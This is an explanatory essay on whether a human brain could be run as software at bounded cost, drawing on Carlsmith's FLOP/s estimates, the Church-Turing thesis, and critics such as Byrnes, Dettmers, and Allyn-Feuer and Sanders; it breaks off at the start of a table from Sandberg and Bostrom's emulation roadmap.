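# Can neuroscience test whether a brain can be run as software at bounded cost?

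## What the assumption says and how it could be false

Forecasts of when machines will think as well as people often assume that a program of bounded cost can reproduce what a human brain does (hereafter "the premise"). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith opens *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, by asking readers to grant that a computer with enough power could, at least in principle, "perform any cognitive task that the human brain can". He then asks how much power is enough. He does not defend the assumption, which he takes to be widely shared, though he lists several writers who dispute it. The older forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who tried to predict the year when available hardware would equal a brain, also depend on the premise.

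The assumption combines three claims, and it is false if any of them is false. The most basic is that brain function is computable, meaning that a Turing machine could reproduce it to any desired accuracy by following a step-by-step procedure. If some process that matters to thought is not computable in this sense, no ordinary computer will be sufficient, whatever its size.

A brain can be run at bounded cost only if some fixed, finite amount of operations, memory and energy is enough for each second of its activity. Even a computable brain might not meet this condition. Every model of it might go wrong unless it included ever finer detail, or the resources needed per second might keep growing as the activity went on.

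Even if the required computation has a ceiling, that ceiling can be out of reach. Carlsmith reports rough estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008, ranging from 10^15 operations per second for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The higher estimate is finite, but it is about 10^25 times the speed of the Fugaku supercomputer, which performs about 4×10^17 operations per second.

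### Two theses with similar names

The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936, does not support the computability claim, although people often cite it in the claim's defense. The thesis concerns computing as the two men understood it, when a "computer" was a clerk who worked out numbers by fixed rules. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) lists what logicians require of such a method: it has finitely many exact instructions, it gives the result in finitely many steps, a human being could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every method of this kind.

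Turing's machine is an idealised version of the clerk. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and has a finite number of internal states. At each step, its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, where it moves and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape. A modern computer does roughly the same thing when it runs a program.

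The evidence for the thesis is strong, because every attempt to define rote calculation exactly has picked out the same class of functions. But the agreement covers only what a clerk can calculate without insight or ingenuity, and those are the abilities that make people doubt whether a program could match a brain. Copeland, a philosopher of computing, calls it the Church-Turing fallacy to infer from the thesis that mental processes are computable. The mistake is easy to make; in the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* a philosopher reports, with some astonishment, having written in an encyclopedia that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can reproduce mental processes.

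The computability claim depends on a thesis about matter. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes this physical thesis from the mathematical one. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a physical thesis in 1985, now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, формulate it as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy, which they call the bold version. A modest version covers only physical systems that compute, so it applies to the brain only if what the brain does counts as computing, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

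The bold version leads to a short argument about brains, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* in order to reject it. The argument is that because the brain is a finite physical system and physical laws govern how it changes over time, a universal computer can simulate those changes as closely as one likes. Their version uses a quantum computer because Deutsch had shown that classical Turing machines cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly. This makes no difference to computability because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, quantum and classical machines compute the same functions and differ at most in running time. The difference in time can be exponential, however, so it may matter a good deal for cost.

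Nobody has proved the bold physical thesis. Copeland and Shagrir class it as an open empirical hypothesis, and objections to it are central to the view that no program could reproduce a brain. It is also stronger than the premise requires. Copeland and Shagrir discuss a hypothetical computer near a rotating black hole that would solve problems no Turing machine can solve. If such a device is physically possible, the thesis is false, but brains may still be computable. The thesis also doesn't limit the computing resources a simulation can use. A simulation that ran for longer than the age of the universe to produce one second of brain activity would satisfy it.

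### A table with every answer in it

An imaginary machine with no intelligence shows that a task can be computable and still require vast computing resources. Aaronson observes that people judge one another to be conscious after very short contact, perhaps a few seconds, so a finite amount of information is enough for the judgement. He generously allows 10^20 bits. A table could list every possible history of a conversation between two people, A and B, up to that length, with B's next action beside each history. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would behave just as B would. Since the table is finite, B's side of the conversation is computable. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. If something stops computers from passing this test, then on Aaronson's argument the obstacle is not that the task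 is uncomputable.

It may well lie in cost. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible histories, so a table for conversations of *n* bits needs about 2^*n* entries. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process. A table for conversations of 406 bits, or about fifty typed characters, would have more entries than that. For conversations of 10^20 bits, the number of entries has about 3×10^19 digits.

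The table would still be fast, because a lookup takes constant time however many entries the table holds (*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, 2015). Measured only by operations per second, it would be among the least demanding machines ever designed. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, compare it to the multiplication tables that children memorize, which save steps by using memory. The bound therefore has to cover memory as well as operations. The table's memory per second of conversation has no limit, because each additional second multiplies the table's total size.

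Aaronson considers the speculation that any program that converses like a person must use resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If so, nothing within the observable universe could simulate a brain, even though the brain's behaviour would be computable. He sees no compelling evidence for this, which is what we would expect if the brain is itself an efficient classical machine. But he also doubts that anyone could prove the speculation at present, even if it were true. Mathematicians have not yet proved even P ≠ NP, the much better defined conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. A proof of the minimum resources needed to simulate human thought is therefore unlikely any time soon, so evidence will have to come from building programs and studying brains.

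Gil Kalai suggested a variant to Aaronson in which an efficient program exists, but finding it would take exponential resources. The premise would then be true but useless to an engineer.

### Doing the tasks and copying the brain

"What a human brain does" is ambiguous. Carlsmith uses it to mean tasks, which he defines as specified relations between inputs and outputs, so any internal method that produces the right outputs will do. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, about as well as an average referee.

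A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, such as regions, cells, stretches of dendrite, molecules or quantum states. To emulate a particular person's brain, researchers would also need to measure that brain well enough to set the model's values. The emulation would have to remember that person's childhood, not just function as a generic competent adult.

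A faithful emulation would perform the brain's tasks, but a program could perform those tasks without resembling a brain. Brain data can therefore support a claim that some amount of computation is enough for the tasks much more readily than a claim that nothing smaller would be. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. The builder can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but this doesn't show how few would do. There may be exceptions. Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, expects the brain's methods to be close to maximally efficient for at least some tasks. For those tasks, the amount of computation the brain uses would be near the minimum.

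The premise leaves open whether a program that did all this would be conscious. Carlsmith excludes consciousness from his definition of a task. Aaronson likewise separates the practical question of whether anyone could write a program that passes a strong Turing test from the metaphysical question of whether it would have experiences. The two answers can differ. According to Aaronson, if the philosopher John Searle learned that a microchip had been controlling his best friend, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person, however convincing the behaviour. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, and trace the disagreement about conscious AI largely to the question of which level of description is critical.

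### The parts of a brain

Most of the relevant experiments are on nerve cells, or neurons, which send and receive electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites that receive most of its input, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries its output away. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage makes a brief jump called a spike.

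The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and push that cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarise the expected size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of both cells, among other factors.

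The simplest model based on this account is the point neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. It leaves out the ways dendrites can transform signals before they reach the cell body. It also leaves out the effects neurons have on one another through peptides and gases that diffuse between cells, direct electrical junctions, and the electric fields they create. Glia, which are non-neuronal cells, may also help process information, and the model omits them too. Much of the disagreement over how much computation it would take to run a brain as software is about how many of these things the program could safely ignore.

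Carlsmith relies on a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, who found 86.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many other cells. Estimates of the number of synapses commonly fall between 10^14 and 10^15, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Biologists have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, but mapping them took more than a dozen years. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

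### Counting the cost

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 graphics processor delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion. The unit gives a common measure for whatever a program would have to do in place of neurons, and using it doesn't imply that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human task performance.

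A figure in FLOP/s leaves out the memory a brain simulation needs. Storing the weights of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at one byte each would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and a realistic model may need more. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights that his large brain simulation required, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. This used more computation to save memory, the opposite of the tradeoff in the lookup table.

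Running a brain as software also requires bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between memory and processor. A brain stores and processes information in the same place, but most computers have to move it back and forth. If a program had to read every one-byte weight a thousand times a second, it would have to move 10^17 to 10^18 bytes per second. When data arrive late, the arithmetic units sit idle. Computers also need energy, and the brain's efficiency is hard to match, since it runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith sets most of these requirements aside by assuming that memory and bandwidth are adequate, though not so abundant as to allow a giant lookup table. He therefore warns against using his FLOP/s figures to infer which actual computers could match a brain.

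Running a program can take far less compute than obtaining it. ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, needs about 10^10 FLOP for one image, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. The premise concerns only the compute needed to run the program. It could be true, and we could have enough compute to run a program at the ceiling, even if nobody had enough to find that program.

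There are four competing views of this assumption: that today's computers are already powerful enough to run a brain, that it would take far more computing power, that no program could reproduce a brain, and that data about brains cannot settle the question. The factual disagreements are about how much a single neuron computes; whether a wiring diagram and simple neuron models can predict activity and behaviour; whether a model must include chemistry, glia and the molecules inside cells; and how much precision remains despite the brain's noise.

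## The view that today's computers are powerful enough

People who think existing hardware could match a human brain claim that most of what happens inside a nerve cell is just one way of implementing a computation in living tissue, and that a program could do the same computation without reproducing those processes. They don't claim that the hardware could simulate a brain molecule by molecule. Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, illustrates the argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* with two ways to multiply a pair of numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the thousands of interacting transistors and wires in a pocket calculator and have the simulated calculator multiply them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude more work. Byrnes thinks a program that simulated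 neurons in order to think would waste effort in the same way.

The waste can be very large. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. Emulators good enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect copy struggled to run it in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's speed. Carlsmith imagines someone estimating the computing power of a V100 graphics processor without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less.

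These examples show that a detailed simulation can be wasteful, but they don't show that a detailed simulation of a brain would be. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that digital computers are fast and reliable because they ignore most of what physically happens inside them. Nobody designed neurons to work that way. Carlsmith also warns that someone who doesn't understand a system may make the opposite error and choose a model too coarse to do the system's job at all.

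Small circuits whose job neuroscientists think they know provide some evidence that a program could take shortcuts when it reproduces what neurons do. A locust jumps out of the way when an object looms toward it. The electrical dynamics of one neuron in the circuit behind this jump seem to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce rhythms that control muscles. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce very similar rhythms. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological machinery also helps it change smoothly between rhythms, and that most models fail to capture this. These examples may also be a biased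 sample, since they exclude circuits that resist simple models.

Artificial neural networks support this view in a different way. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, and engineers can often replace one such function with another. Networks of these units perform very complex tasks, whereas models that include more biology have no comparable practical record. This makes it plausible that a neuron's usefulness comes from something equally simple, though it doesn't show that neurons work like artificial units.

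### The estimates of Moravec and Kurzweil

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. According to Carlsmith's survey of earlier work, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections. In 1999 he assumed 10^14 of them, each capable of 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2×10^16. In 2005 he added estimates based on working software. One, of about 10^14, came from Lloyd Watts's simulations of how the auditory system locates sounds. Another came from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The simulation used 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron, and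 Kurzweil multiplied the per-neuron figure by 10^11 neurons to get 10^15. His upper bound for simulating a particular person's personality was higher, at 10^19, because it allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse to cover interactions within dendrites.

Several other writers have published similar figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate and differed mainly in the values they used. As Carlsmith notes, if that approach is wrong, none of their estimates is a good guide.

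Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil devoted a chapter to software, while Moravec argued that, under the circumstances of the time, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

### Counting signals at synapses

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of his longer study, describes four ways to estimate a number of FLOP/s from facts about the brain. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. This method assumes that a process inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the cell, whatever else it left out.

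Most of the budget goes on spikes arriving at synapses:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Some used 100 spikes per second, which certain neurons can exceed in short bursts. Carlsmith relies mostly on evidence about the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may oversample the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

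The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition, of the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The high figure of 100 covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for reproducing how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, with a margin for other complications.

A program must also decide when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor expense. But the usual models update each neuron at every time step, whether or not anything has happened, and there may be a thousand or more steps per second. Carlsmith's figures for three common models, scaled up to 10^11 neurons, cover the same range as the synapse budget:

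| Model of the firing decision | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, as in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | about 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to regard the Hodgkin-Huxley model as more detailed than task performance requires. The main evidence against this view comes from deep networks trained to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. Scaled up to the whole brain, their computation would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s.

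Learning requires further computation, because synaptic weights change with experience. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for this and calls it one of the largest uncertainties in the method. He gives indirect reasons for not going higher. The growth of new synapses and many other lasting changes are slow or rare compared with spikes. The standard training method for artificial networks takes only about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Several experts he consulted also favoured figures in this range. But there is no agreed model of how the brain learns, so the comparison with artificial networks may be misleading.

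He estimates that the remaining signals, including those from glia and from chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little. He thinks each is slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant to tasks than ordinary spiking.

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 seems wide enough to cover uncertainty about the number of synapses (a factor of ten), the firing rate (another ten) and the computation per spike (a hundred), but one assumption could push the total outside it. The estimate counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving, a choice that Carlsmith acknowledges "is doing a lot of work". If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would make between 10^17 and 10^18 updates per second, and each would need at least one FLOP.

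Computing only when spikes arrive is easier to defend for signal transmission than for learning. If a synapse's weight stays the same between spikes, a program has nothing to compute during that time, and at least one large brain simulation has updated its synapses only when spikes arrived. But learning may depend on chemical quantities that keep changing between spikes. Even if a synapse rarely changes strength, a program might have to track those quantities constantly to determine when the strength should change.

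Carlsmith says he reached the range by starting with one FLOP per spike and noting that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications, so his budgets for transmission, firing and learning are not independent estimates. He finds the case that the range is too high stronger than the case that it is too low. One reason it may be too high is that groups of thousands of neurons often vary together along only about ten dimensions, so modelling each neuron separately may be excessive.

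### Scaling up from vision

The functional method avoids having to decide how much biological detail a simulation needs. It measures the computation used by a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, then multiplies that figure to estimate the computation needed for the whole brain. Its weak points are the assumption that the program does the whole job and the choice of multiplier.

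Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, but it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Deep networks that predict the output of retinal cells in response to natural images suggest that the retina's work would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith therefore gets 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 from the networks.

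The range based on the networks lies mostly above his mechanistic one. He treats this as only weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, since nobody has shown that the retina's job requires networks of that size. This is reasonable, but the same doubt applies whenever someone estimates how much computation a brain function needs from how much an existing program uses. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

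Carlsmith's second application uses the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep pace with them. For the two other numbers he needs, Carlsmith's middle guesses are that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of classification, and that the network would need 100 times as much computation to classify images as well as a person does.

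The visual cortex contains roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of its capacity is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. More generous and more cautious guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith describes the two guessed parameters as "very made-up", and the result depends directly on them. But for the answer to be far above 10^17, a model of just 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive the signals, would have to need 1,000 times as much computation as the image classifier. That could be true, but it would be surprising for such a small piece of tissue. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

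### The energy limit

The limit method starts from physics instead of biology. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy that any device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is roughly 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

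20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second.

Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this figure to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 if the computer used the multiplier designs current when he wrote.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain erases, not how many FLOP a digital computer would need to produce the same behaviour. We can therefore conclude that 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain only if we assume that a computer can reproduce the useful effect of each bit erasure with no more than about one FLOP. Physics doesn't guarantee this. In theory, a device can perform arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits. A physical process that uses almost no energy may also take a lot of computation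 to simulate, as chemists who model molecules know well. If the brain gets useful work out of such processes, we can infer little from its energy use about how much computation is needed to copy them digitally.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that the required FLOP/s is far below the Landauer limit. Their better arguments depend on how inefficient brain tissue is. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Byrnes points out that a cell uses energy in proportion to the distance a spike travels along an axon, although moving a bit involves no irreversible computation. A typical spike in the cortex gives off 10^10 to 10^11 *kT* of energy. For the required FLOP/s to reach the limit, every spike would have to perform an enormous amount of indispensable computation, which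 Byrnes finds not credible.

Dividing 7×10^21 by Laughlin's factors gives between 7×10^13 and 7×10^16 bits per second, well inside the mechanistic range. The match is suggestive, but it still depends on the assumption that links bits to FLOP. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, but he says that physics doesn't impose a clean upper bound here.

### Traffic between cells

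The communication method infers how much a brain computes from how much information it moves. It relies on the fact that a computer whose processors wait for data gains little from faster arithmetic. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and hasn't checked the two estimates he reports.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated the brain's communication capacity and judged it similar to or lower than that of a V100 GPU. If computing power scales with communication capacity, the brain would need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, used a benchmark that measures how many links per second a computer can follow in a search through a random network. The group counted each spike at a synapse as one link followed and estimated that the brain follows 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per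 link, so the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, although both start from communication. The ratio of arithmetic to communication in a supercomputer depends on what its engineers could build and what its users wanted to run. There is no obvious reason for evolution to have produced the same ratio in brains, so this method adds little to the other three.

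### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to write. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. These are personal degrees of belief, and someone who accepts both could still give a probability of almost one half to a requirement above 10^15 FLOP/s.

He warns that his training is in philosophy, not neuroscience. He spoke with more than 30 experts but made no rigorous attempt to find a representative group, and he says his way of finding them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower requirements. This matters because expert opinion supports several of his steps, most clearly the decision to add almost nothing for glia and diffusing chemicals. Some of the experts also told him that scientists' views on the subject can come from gut feeling or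 from the tradition they trained in.

Given the warning about software, we could learn only a limited amount even from a correct estimate. Carlsmith says that his best guesses don't imply that such systems will arrive soon.

As in his comparison with the steel bridge, his figures describe amounts of computing power that would be enough, not the minimum needed. The two can be far apart, as in chess. Byrnes, developing a remark of Christiano's, notes that a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable parameters plays chess far better than any person, while a honey bee's brain has perhaps a billion synapses. An estimate of the computing power needed for expert chess, based on grandmasters' brains, would have been sufficient but vastly too large. We don't know how many other human abilities are like chess in this way. Christiano says that science probably makes better use of a brain than chess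 does, but nobody knows how much better.

The difference also affects how we should interpret the 10% figure. Evidence that a faithful model of the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s would not show that the brain's tasks need that much, since a less faithful program might perform them with less computation. High estimates are therefore harder to defend than low ones.

### One gaming PC

Hardware has improved since Carlsmith wrote. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200, an accelerator widely installed in data centres in 2025, performs about 2×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, twice what he thinks is probably enough. El Capitan, the supercomputer at the top of the TOP500 ranking in June 2025, reached about 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 17 times the upper end of his mechanistic range. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would still take almost 600 El Capitans or half a million B200s.

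Byrnes makes a bolder claim than Carlsmith. He gives a 75% probability that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as capable in science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that researchers have had about three years, after learning how to build such an AI, to make it efficient. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people had estimated how much computation an AI with human abilities would use, and their median was more than a thousand times higher than Byrnes's estimate.

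He reaches this conclusion by adjusting Carlsmith's calculation. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 and a firing rate near the low end, and he allows one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then divides by perhaps another 100 for the difference between simulating neurons and running their algorithm directly, as in the calculator example, and concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. The smaller number of synapses is a reasonable reading of the evidence. But he says he offers the factor of 100 without justification, and it presupposes that someone has discovered the algorithm.

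Memory is a more serious obstacle. At one byte per synapse, a brain's weights would fill at least 500 B200s, each of which holds a little under 200 gigabytes. Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a large language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts. He also guesses that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which a single B200 could read 100 times a second.

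In 2024 he raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He didn't think this changed his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading it all would take ten times as long. He suggests that much of the information might lie dormant at any moment, in which case the program wouldn't have to read it all for each thought. Whether a program could work that way depends on an algorithm nobody has yet written.

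One commenter on the post objected that heavily compressed memory usually takes more work to use, so the amount of information in a brain may be a poor guide to the size of a circuit that can use it quickly. The commenter also argued that a graphics card reaches its full speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the required computation from 10^14 to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Fetching a separate byte for each synaptic event would require 10^14 bytes per second, a hundred times what the card can move.

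Byrnes lists a mistake about memory among the most plausible ways he could be wrong. If the commenter is right, running a brain's worth of computation would take a hundred to a thousand gaming cards instead of one. A gaming PC would then not be enough, but a large data centre already contains far more hardware than that.

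## The view that the cost is far higher

Some people accept that a program could reproduce what a brain does, but think estimates such as Carlsmith's leave out most of the computation. They expect the upper limit to be thousands or millions of times higher than 10^15 FLOP/s. Some of them reach this conclusion by adding up the processing inside nerve cells that simple models omit. The view also draws support from neuroscientists' simulations, the most detailed of which need a whole supercomputer to model part of a mouse's brain.

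### Each neuron as a small network

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's method of multiplying the number of connections by a firing rate was out of date. The method treats a neuron's branches as passive cables, but recordings had shown that a stretch of dendrite can discharge on its own when its voltage rises far enough. This discharge, called a dendritic spike, opens channels along its path and amplifies signals in neighbouring branches. Dettmers compared the neuron to a convolutional network, which recognises images by applying the same small grid of weights at many positions and keeping the strongest responses. If he is right, one neuron computes roughly as much as a small network, rather than the single unit assumed in point-neuron models.

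He then calculated how much computing power such neurons would need. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny, sit in the cerebellum and have about four dendrites each. He gave each one a grid of 3 branches by 4 dendrites by 5 time steps, or 60 values. The cerebellum also contains about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with around 1,000 dendrites and 100,000 synapses, and he gave each of these a grid of 50,000 values. His total for the whole brain was 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

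Dettmers calls this estimate a lower bound because it omits learning, glia, gene regulation, the proteins inside the cell and several other processes that he thinks matter. But it is a lower bound only for his method, which uses convolutions. He writes that a standard way of solving a neuron's equations step by step takes much less computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolutions because engineers know how to train them, so a model built from them could learn something useful. That is a practical reason to prefer convolutions, but it doesn't show that a brain's work requires them.

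Some of Dettmers's inputs are also doubtful. He gets the five time steps by converting the 80 to 200 milliseconds that a person needs to recognise an object into video frames. Recognition involves much of the brain, so its duration is weak evidence of how long one neuron holds a signal. He also writes that most neurons complete their cycle of receiving inputs and firing 50 to 1,000 times a second. The energy measurements that Carlsmith relies on imply an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, so any estimate that multiplied work per spike by Dettmers's rates would be at least 50 times too high.

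Nearly all the computation in his total is in the cerebellum, but he assigns "almost all important functions" to the cerebrum, so the total is a poor guide to how much computation thought requires. His argument that dendrites do something a point neuron cannot is more likely to hold up, and experiments on single cells can test how much that adds.

### A brain as a yardstick for price

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Ari Allyn-Feuer trained in bioinformatics and Ted Sanders in semiconductor physics, and they wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely in the long run, but doubt that it will soon be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour.

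Their argument about price has three premises. The first is that the brain is the best available guide to how much computation such a system needs. The second is that current hardware is about 100,000 times less efficient than a brain, in both money and energy. The third is that chips will improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years, because transistors are approaching known physical limits and nothing is ready to replace them. If so, a program that computed as much as the brain would still cost about 1,000 times too much by then. They give a 16% probability that running an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming researchers have already found the algorithms and a way to train them quickly.

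Their estimate is as high as 16% because they are unsure how closely software must follow the brain. They think it 80% likely that an AGI will need an amount of computation within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. Given their estimate for the brain, that means about 10^16 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and the low end is within Carlsmith's range. They say an AGI might need much less computation than a brain because a program has fewer design constraints, or much more because early versions of any technology tend to be inefficient. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith less than the central figures suggest.

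### How cost rises with the level of detail

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not commit themselves to one estimate of the brain's computation. Their *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists levels of detail at which a model could stop, and most of the levels come with a rough cost for running a human brain in real time:

| Where the model stops | What it tracks | FLOP/s |
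|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of cells | 10^15 |
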